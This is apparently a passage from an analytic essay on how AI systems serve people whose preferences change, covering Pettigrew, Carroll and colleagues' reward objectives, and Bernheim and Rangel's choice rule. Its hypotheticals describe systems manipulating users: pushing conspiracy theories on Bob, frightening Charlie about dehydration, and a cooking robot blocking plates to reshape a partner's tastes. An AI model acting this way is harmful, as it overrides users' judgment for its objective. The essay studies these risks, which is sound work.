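| Stay | 60 | 50 | 60 |

With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.4 for the future, moving scores 2 + 20 + 32 = 54 and staying scores 6 + 25 + 24 = 55, so she stays. If the present and the future swap weights, moving scores higher, 58 to 56. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to setting them.

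The method also assumes that an 80 from the Hanna who has moved means the same as an 80 from the Hanna of today. Utilities derived from choices between gambles don't guarantee this. They fix how the options compare for one self, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If life in the new city makes Hanna score everything 10 points higher, her 80 equals a 70 on today's scale. Under the second set of weights, moving then drops to 53, and she should stay.

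Pettigrew answers that the values of different selves can be put on one scale, and examines proposals that economists and philosophers developed for comparing different people. A simple approach is to find two things that Hanna values equally before and after the move, such as avoiding toothache and spending a weekend with her sister, and line up the scales at those points. This assumes that the move didn't change how much she values either one. If she grows apart from her sister, the scales will be wrong. This seems a good reason to distrust comparisons that show small differences between selves, though not large ones. Most people are confident that a mild disappointment now matters less than years of misery later, even without a common scale to prove it.

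Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's approach as a significant step forward but raise two further problems. If Hanna resets the weights each time she makes a decision, she may start plans that she later abandons, which is the same difficulty Strotz described. Her present utilities may also be impossible to separate from the weights, because her liking for the idea of moving may already include some concern for her future self. Pettigrew answers the second problem by distinguishing what a self values at a particular moment from its overall judgment, which combines the values of several selves. Clicks and ratings don't separate the two, though the distinction is clear in theory.

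### A poet who will hate poetry

Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a poet into a problem for an AI assistant. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. The assistant can motivate him, but if it does, he will become a poet and find that he dislikes being one.

To score the assistant's options, suppose it decides once a year for four years. In the original example, the unhappy Derek scores each period as a poet at −10. The other numbers are invented. The ambitious Derek scores a year as a poet at +10, and both score a year without poetry at 0. Encouragement takes a year to turn him into a poet. If the encouragement stops, he finishes that year as a poet, gives up, and then longs for poetry again.

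| The assistant's plan | Initial preferences | Preferences at each moment | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him in all four years | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for three years, then stop | 30 | −30 | 30 |

Under both plans with encouragement, Derek is a poet in years two, three and four. His initial preferences favour either plan over doing nothing. If each year is judged by how he experiences it at the time, the assistant should leave him alone. If his final preferences judge the whole period, the assistant should encourage him and stop just before the end. Under that plan, Derek is ambitious again when he judges the three miserable years, and he no longer has to live through them. Carroll and colleagues' version leads to the same three recommendations.

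They think the assistant should leave Derek alone, but accept that readers may disagree. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people knowingly make the same choice about their vocations. Adding up his scores at each moment ignores that choice. But an assistant that serves only his initial preferences would encourage him just as firmly if the unhappy Derek scored each year at −1,000.

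### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others. In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end, and Σ is a sum over all steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θt(t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning the person into a more generous judge |
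| Final reward | Σ R_θH(t) | People often judge best in hindsight | Permits any manipulation that the final person approves of |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(t) | If later preferences don't count, the system has no reason to change them | Lock-in, and possibly misery for the later person |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ R_θ(t), averaged over the states the person would be in at step t under inaction | Lets the person develop as they would have without the system | Ignores improvements the system could bring, and can still change the person |
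| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θt(t), using only policies under which the person develops as under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | R_θt(t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Clickbait, and less useful systems |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ*(t) for one chosen state θ* | One version of the person is the right judge | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person |
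| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | A policy that no reachable state ranks below inaction, and that nothing else allowed improves on for one state without costing another | Harms no version of the person | Often permits only inaction |

Developers already use some of these objectives without having chosen them. Training a reward model once and then optimising against it for a long time resembles the initial reward objective. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. If each whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks more like the myopic reward. These comparisons are loose, since annotators usually judge answers for other people.

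Some of the most ambitious proposals are versions of the privileged reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for instance, would serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can consult that version of Hanna, so a developer would have to guess what she would want.

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy for each objective in several small examples. Besides Derek, the table below includes Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and a feed that can show news or clickbait. It also includes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged now, but once she has exercised she will want the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The table leaves out the privileged reward, because the best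 policy under it depends on which version of the person the developer picks. Where several policies tie, the table shows the one Carroll and colleagues consider least desirable.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Feed | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Push conspiracy theories | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the end | Nudge |
| Final | Push conspiracy theories | Encourage, then stop | News | Nudge |
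| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Unanimity | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Only the constrained objective and the unanimity rule avoid pushing Bob, encouraging Derek and showing clickbait. But news is the default in the feed example, so in all four cases these two objectives lead to what would have happened anyway, which gives little reason to build a system that follows either one.

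The Bob and Diana examples have the same scores in the same places and differ only in the story. Any objective that nudges Diana off the sofa therefore also radicalises Bob. Anyone who thinks that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone can't get both results from a formula that uses only the scores.

The obvious answer is that the examples leave out whatever makes the two cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false, and that a developer with this information could treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues agree that this would work for simple examples, but doubt that anyone could collect all the morally relevant facts for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at the same time.

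*Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into four layers, short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which is one kind of information that a single score leaves out. On the sofa, Diana wants to rest but probably still values being fit, and a trainer that learns only from her irritation at the nudge will miss this. Giving priority to the deeper layers would support the nudge, but it wouldn't reliably protect Bob, because being a conspiracy theorist may become part of his identity.

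### How serving initial preferences can go wrong

Serving people's initial preferences can cause lock-in, in which a system holds people to preferences they might otherwise have left behind, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measure his preferences. The system will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovers, it will try to convert him back, because it still scores everything by his initial preferences. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot serving those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them later.

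A cooking game shows how a system could influence a person's preferences without persuading them. A person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and enjoys each job more after doing it. Suppose they start out enjoying only deliveries. If the robot serves this initial preference, it has a reason to keep them from ever handling onions, even when doing so would improve the team's score, because they might start to like it. If the robot instead serves whatever they prefer at each moment, it has a reason to make them like handling onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so they could get more enjoyment from the onions. The robot can do this by blocking the plates until the person gives up on deliveries and learns to like onions.

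Measuring preferences again doesn't necessarily end lock-in. By then Bob may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories, and the updated reward model will reflect his request. People also want some lock-in. The Russian nobleman asked for it, as did Alice when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests. Unlike Bob, they chose to be bound, although neither could know how their later self would feel about it.

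Serving only a person's initial preferences can also change them. It removes the reward for changing preferences as such, but achieving what the person initially wants may still change their preferences. For example, Derek initially wants to be a poet, but becoming one would make him dislike it.

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can't directly make him drink more, but it can make him anxious about dehydration. If it scares him into aiming for three units, he drinks two. Judged by his initial preferences, this outcome is perfect and scores 0, compared with −1 before. But he now wants three units and worries about his health, and he scores his situation at −5.

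### What every version of the person would accept

The unanimity rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to change people, but only if every reachable version of the person thinks the system's policy π at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the total score the person in state θ expects to give everything that happens, including what happens while they are in another state. A state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Inaction always passes the rule's test, so the rule adds an efficiency condition, which forbids the system from choosing a policy if another permitted policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest.

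The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but the present Taylor and both future Taylors agree that remaining undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, but either would be an improvement.

It also avoids having to compare utilities between versions of Taylor. Each version compares two policies on its own scale, so nobody has to know whether a cook's 80 equals a teacher's 80.

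A common test of a nudge is whether people judge themselves better off after it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Pettigrew takes up this objection, and his alternative, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. He applies this test to people's overall judgments, which already give some weight to their other selves, so it should be easier to satisfy than the unanimity rule.

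The unanimity rule is strict because it gives every reachable version of the person a veto. The original Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, the unhappy Derek vetoes poetry and the tired Diana vetoes the nudge. The more ways a person could develop, the less likely all the versions are to agree. If each version had an independent 95% chance of accepting a policy, 20 versions would all accept it 36% of the time, and 50 versions only 8% of the time. Real selves have a lot in common, so their verdicts wouldn't be independent, but a single objection would still block the policy. Even a small objection is enough, because weighing a small loss to one version against a large gain to another would require the comparisons that the rule avoids.

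The reachable versions also include people who would exist only if the system manipulated them. Suppose an assistant could, over several months, turn Hanna into someone who despises science. That version of Hanna would veto showing astronomy videos to Hanna today, even if the assistant did not intend to create that version. A developer could deny the veto to versions that result from manipulation, but would then need to say which influences count as manipulation, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

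A veto against change also protects whatever happens when the system does nothing, good or bad. Under this rule, the app could leave Diana on the sofa every evening for ten years. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its developers should ask whether to build it at all. That seems right for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but too cautious for a fitness app that people have chosen to install, as Diana presumably did because she wanted it to overrule her now and then.

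### Adding the mental state to the model

Someone used to standard models might think that preferences seem to change only because the model leaves out the person's mental state. If the developer adds that state to the description of the world, a single fixed reward function can score poetry differently for an ambitious Derek and an unhappy Derek. Stigler and Becker similarly explained changes in taste by changes in a person's stock of capital.

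Using the larger description, which includes Bob's preferences, is legitimate, but the developer still has to choose the scores. When the system first pushes a conspiracy theory on Bob, he starts the step as his original self, who scores it at −100, and ends it as a conspiracy theorist, who would score it at +100. The larger description contains both facts, but the reward function can give the step only one score. A score of −100 follows Bob's preferences at the start of the step, while a different score would favour a different version of him. If the developer uses his preferences at the start of every step, the result is the real-time reward, with all its incentives to change Bob.

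The larger description also makes it easy to overlook people's opinions about times when they will be in another state. Hanna may object today to a future in which a feed has manipulated her and she is happy about it. If only her future self scores that future, today's objection is left out of the calculation.

Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary model with a fixed reward can represent any objective that scores the whole course of events. The model keeps a record of everything that has happened, including every change in the person's mental state, and gives the total score as a reward at the end. Depending on which fixed reward is chosen, the best plan can be to leave Derek alone or to make him a poet.

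## When a preference is stable enough to act on

Derek's assistant had exact information about what each version of him wanted. Developers of real systems have only people's answers and clicks, and have to decide when these are good enough to act on. They can check whether a preference is stable, but it may be stable because the person has thought about it or because they have never had a chance to question it.

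### Four tests

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people with a genuine preference tend to give the same answer when asked again later or in equivalent wording, and to act on it. A developer could also check whether people keep the preference after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over.

| Test | What a failure can reveal | How a preference can pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
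| Same answer later | A guess, a passing mood or a real change | The person misreads the question the same way every time |
| Same answer under other wordings | A preference constructed from the wording | Every wording contains a term that people understand differently |
| Matching choices | A flattering self-description | The choices come from habit, or the menu lacks what the person wants |
| Same answer after information and reflection | A preference that depends on a false belief | The information is one-sided |

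Someone who has learned something should answer differently, so failing the first test is not always a fault. Passing it doesn't show that annotators are judging the same quality. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may give the same answers the same ratings for years, but the reward model will still blend three qualities into one score. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on why annotators disagree. Separate models for different people may be appropriate if their values differ, but if they understand the word differently, the developer needs a better question. Repeating the original question won't distinguish these cases, but asking annotators what they meant by "helpful" might.

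Choices don't settle the matter either. The phone users in the earlier experiment chose to spend hours on their apps and also chose to set limits on those hours.

The last test seems the most demanding, but full information can change what a person wants as well as correct their mistakes. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if they already knew everything publicly available. That loss is not evidence about whether learning is good for them now. Thoma would let information correct people's beliefs about how to get what they want, but leave their basic wants unchanged. If Hanna wants accurate news, learning who makes the clips can legitimately change which item she prefers, but a briefing that made her stop caring about accuracy would not test her preference.

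Bob could pass all four tests after the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, because the tests measure how firmly he holds a preference, not how he came to have it. He asks for more conspiracy theories every month, however the developer words the question, and he watches what he asks for. When he reflects on the preference, he starts from the theories he now believes, so he keeps it.

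### Rankings that no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule for people whose choices conflict. They divide each choice situation into a menu of options and an ancillary condition, or frame. The frame is anything that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter when someone else judges the outcome, such as the order of the options. To separate the two, they suggest asking what would change if another person chose on the chooser's behalf. A car's colour belongs to the option because it stays the same whoever chooses the car, while the position of a clip on Hanna's screen belongs to the frame because it matters only while she is choosing.

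Their rule is then:

x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is also available, in any admissible choice situation

Suppose Hanna chooses as follows on the January screen, which lists reports first, and the June screen, which plays clips automatically at the top:

| Menu | January screen | June screen |
|---|---|---|
| Report, summary | Report | Report |
| Summary, clip | Summary | Clip |
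| Report, clip | Report | Clip |
| Report, summary, clip | Report | Clip |

She never picks the summary when she could have the report, so the ranking of report over summary survives. The rankings of report over clip and summary over clip drop out because her choices on the two screens contradict each other. A feed that followed the rule could lead with the report or the clip, but not with the summary while a report was available.

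The surviving rankings can't form a cycle. If the report beat the summary, the summary beat the clip and the clip beat the report, Hanna could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because each item would be ruled out by another. Since she does choose something, the cycle is impossible. So a trader couldn't exploit a planner who followed this rule, as he could the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice that it admits.

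When the options are amounts of money, the rule gives a range. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which the median value of a coffee mug was $3.12 for students choosing between the mug and cash, and $7.12 for students who already had the mug and could sell it. If one person had both valuations, then under the rule she would be better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but the rule would not rank the mug against $5. Bernheim and Rangel show that such gaps close as the inconsistencies get smaller, and that the rule then gives the same answers as ordinary welfare economics.

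However, developers couldn't apply the rule directly to a click log, because a single mistaken click would remove a ranking. If Hanna always prefers the report to the summary but picks the wrong one 10% of the time, the chance that she never picks the summary in 20 choices is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Bernheim and Rangel apply the rule to the choices that a theory of someone's behaviour predicts, so a developer would first have to remove random error from the log, which is difficult.

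When every menu appears under every frame, and the choices under each frame follow a consistent ranking, the rule amounts to treating each frame as a separate self and requiring them all to agree. It therefore resembles Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule and has a similar weakness, in that fewer rankings remain as a developer admits more choice situations.

### Who decides which choices count

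The result in Hanna's example depends on admitting both screens. If the developer excludes the June screen, the rule ranks the report first, the summary second and the clip last. If the developer excludes the January screen instead, the clip comes first and the summary last. A company that earned more from clips could easily find reasons to exclude the January screen as outdated.

Bernheim and Rangel want evidence that a person misunderstood the options before anyone excludes that person's choice. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Nobody would conclude that these visitors wanted to be hit. In Hanna's case, the developer could ask her after a June session which reports had been on the screen. If she hadn't noticed any, the developer would have a good reason to disregard her choice of the clip. If she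 had read the headlines and still picked the clip, her choice should stand.

Bernheim and Rangel object to letting Hanna decide which of her own choices count, because that decision is another choice, made in its own frame. If she decides on Sunday that her Sunday plans should override her Monday impulses, she is again choosing in advance, and the dispute is about whether choices made in advance deserve more weight. A further choice about that choice would raise the same problem.

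Many inconsistent choices involve no misunderstanding. Infante and colleagues discuss a study in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. If they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, regardless of when the snack would arrive. The workers understood the options, which included apples and Mars bars. Psychology can explain why hunger drew their attention to the Mars bar, but not which snack they should have picked.

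Infante and colleagues contrast this with households that fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for identical energy. It is reasonable to call that a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Most choices in a news feed, like the choice of snack, have no such ranking, so the rule can't settle them and a developer needs another way to decide.

### What a mistake would cost

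A developer can rarely be certain that a preference is settled. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a preference gains g if it is settled and loses l if it isn't, both compared with not acting. If p is the probability that the preference is settled, acting pays on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

which is the same as

p > l / (g + l)

With a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 9, the system should act only if p is above 0.9. If the worst outcome is a dull film and the possible loss is only 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. Keswani and colleagues make a similar comparison without the formula. A system that misjudges people's taste in films leaves them poorly entertained, while one that misjudges their views on allocating medical resources can do far more harm.

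The probability p is not the same as test-retest stability. In the earlier example based on Converse's model, the answers were consistent with either 20 or all 100 of the 100 people having a settled opinion. For a person picked at random, p would be 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a threshold of 0.9 would lead to opposite decisions.

The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses go into the formula. If a platform earns 1 from acting and bears 1 of the 9 points of loss, while Hanna bears the other 8, the platform's own threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The platform could then make money on average by acting on preferences that it thinks are barely more likely than not to be settled.

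Asking again can be worthwhile when p is just below the threshold. Suppose p is 0.8 and the stakes are again 1 and 9, so acting immediately would lose 1 point on average. Someone with a settled preference repeats their answer 90% of the time, and someone without one does so 50% of the time. The table shows the results of asking again and getting the same answer.

| Further matching answers | Probability that the preference is settled | Decision |
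|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Don't act |
| 1 | 0.88 | Don't act |
| 2 | 0.93 | Act |

Asking one extra question doesn't help here, because neither answer would change the decision, but asking two does. There is a 70% chance that both answers match the original, and acting only if they do gains about 0.2 points on average, so the questions are worth asking if the time and annoyance they cause amount to a loss of less than that. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Someone who remembers their last answer, or misreads the question again, provides no new evidence, so the developer should reword the question and wait a while before asking again.

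Making the action reversible can be even better. Suppose a trial version gains only 0.8 but limits the loss to 1, because the system can undo it. The threshold drops to 1/1.8, or 0.56. At a p of 0.8, starting the trial right away gains 0.44 on average, more than twice as much as asking two more questions and then making a permanent change. More generally, *Constructive Alignment* recommends that when a system is unsure what someone wants, or the person's preferences are unstable, it should favour actions that preserve their future options, including their freedom to change their mind.

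Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects, though. The phone users' habits outlasted the payments that had changed them, and switching off X's algorithm didn't remove the accounts people had followed because of it. A trial can also make someone stop wanting to end it. If Hanna tries an all-clip feed for a month and acquires a taste for it, she may never switch back to the old one. A developer could end the trial automatically and have her choose again after some time on the old feed, which would at least give a temporary habit time to fade.

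### Which changes are legitimate

No stability threshold would protect Bob, because his preference for conspiracy theories is settled and the objection is to how he acquired it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, it would also wrong Hanna to keep basing her feed on her January profile after she had thought better of it.

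Some cases are fairly clear. Hanna may come to want the job in another city because an assistant helped her compare rents and talk through what she would miss. Few people would object to this, because she learned something and reflected on it. More would object if the assistant had deceived her with an invented salary figure, or worn her down by raising the subject every evening until she gave in.

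Changes that bypass Hanna's judgment are harder to classify. Mere exposure to something, for example, can make people like it without giving them a reason to. A feed that used this effect to make her fond of a brand would seem manipulative. But people come to love the music they grew up with in much the same way, and few people think they should give it up. A ban on every influence that doesn't work through reasons would therefore be too broad. It seems more relevant whether Hanna could have noticed the change and stopped it, and whether someone else was steering it for their own benefit. Both questions are hard to answer clearly for a feed that she opened voluntarily and that a company tuned for watch time.

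*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, turns the distinction into instructions for classifying conversations. Under these instructions, a change counts as distortion only if the user links their regret or discomfort to the AI's influence on their values. Regretting an action is not enough. Warning signs include a user saying "I guess you're right" and later calling the new view inauthentic, feeling talked into it, or resenting having left a moral judgment to the AI. A new position that fits the user's deeper commitments counts as legitimate development.

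These strict criteria should prevent many false accusations, but they can detect only influence that eventually fails. They would miss Bob, who has no regrets and would never complain. A count based on them is therefore better evidence that distortion happens than of how often it happens.

*Constructive Alignment* relies less on complaints. Besides limiting how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, it proposes that:

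- the system should not increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values beyond a set tolerance;
- the person should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end;
- the system should not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs on which the person's preferences depend.

Asking whether someone endorses a change afterwards is a weak safeguard by itself, because Bob will endorse his conversion. The condition about factual error is more useful because it rules out turning him into a conspiracy theorist but allows a trainer to nudge Diana off the sofa, as long as the trainer doesn't mislead her. Carroll and colleagues' scores could not distinguish those two cases. The condition can also rule out deception that uses only true statements, like the assistant's selective examples in the earlier number game.

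The condition applies only to factual beliefs, not to moral disagreements. It would not rule out a feed that gave Hanna a taste for shocking clips without changing her beliefs. The developer would have to rely on the limits on influence to prevent that, and *Constructive Alignment* leaves open how strict these should be. Somebody also has to decide what the facts are, which is easy for a salary and much harder for many political questions.

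### Whether overriding a preference is paternalistic

The usual defence of recommender systems is that they estimate what people prefer and help them get it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that research on these systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science has since contradicted. They don't rule out a justification, and they outline research that might provide a better foundation for one. But if they are right, a platform can't defend its feed just by showing that people click on what it recommends.

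The obvious reply is that ignoring Hanna's clicks because they are unstable is worse than acting on them, since the company will replace her judgment with its own and call the result what she really wants. Infante and colleagues raise a similar objection to economists who try to reconstruct the preferences people would have if they reasoned correctly. In their view, this assumes that there is a perfectly rational person inside the real one, and psychology gives no reason to believe this. They compare it with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake, and calling it one would only make the parent's decision look less paternalistic.

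Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler have argued that paternalism is unavoidable when people's choices depend on how the options are arranged. A cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and customers tend to take what is prominent, so the director can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off. The first part of this argument clearly applies to feeds, which have to put something at the top. The conclusion doesn't follow as easily, because having to influence customers doesn't give the director any special knowledge of what is good for them. A platform that earns money from watch time is also a less trustworthy judge of this than a cafeteria director with nothing to gain.

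Thoma defends a middle position, in which people start with desires about features of the options, such as taste, price and healthiness, and form a preference between the options only when they have to choose. Others can sometimes show that the choice was a mistake by the person's own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid a mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. Thoma thinks economists should defer to people's choices unless there is clear evidence of such a mistake. When a person's choices conflict, there may be no fact about which option serves her better, because her desires don't settle how to weigh taste against health. Bernheim and Rangel's rule suits this view because it leaves such comparisons open.

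Refusing to act on an unstable preference is also different from overriding it. If Hanna's choices between reports and clips depend on the screen, a developer can stop treating her clicks on clips as proof that she wants more of them, without deciding that she ought to read reports. The developer could then show her both and let her switch between feeds. Overriding her preference would mean hiding the clips for her own good, which would require much stronger evidence.

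Robert Sugden, a critic of reconstructed preferences, goes further. As Thoma explains, he would stop ranking outcomes by what people prefer and count people as better off whenever they gain options without losing any. For a feed, this would favour adding a chronological tab or a filter over guessing what Hanna really wants. But more options don't always help people choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour and takes nothing when there are thirty. By Sugden's criterion, the shopper is better off with thirty. A platform that offers two options also keeps a good deal of influence, because it has to pick the default. X already had a chronological tab before the experiment there, yet most participants had been using the algorithmic default.
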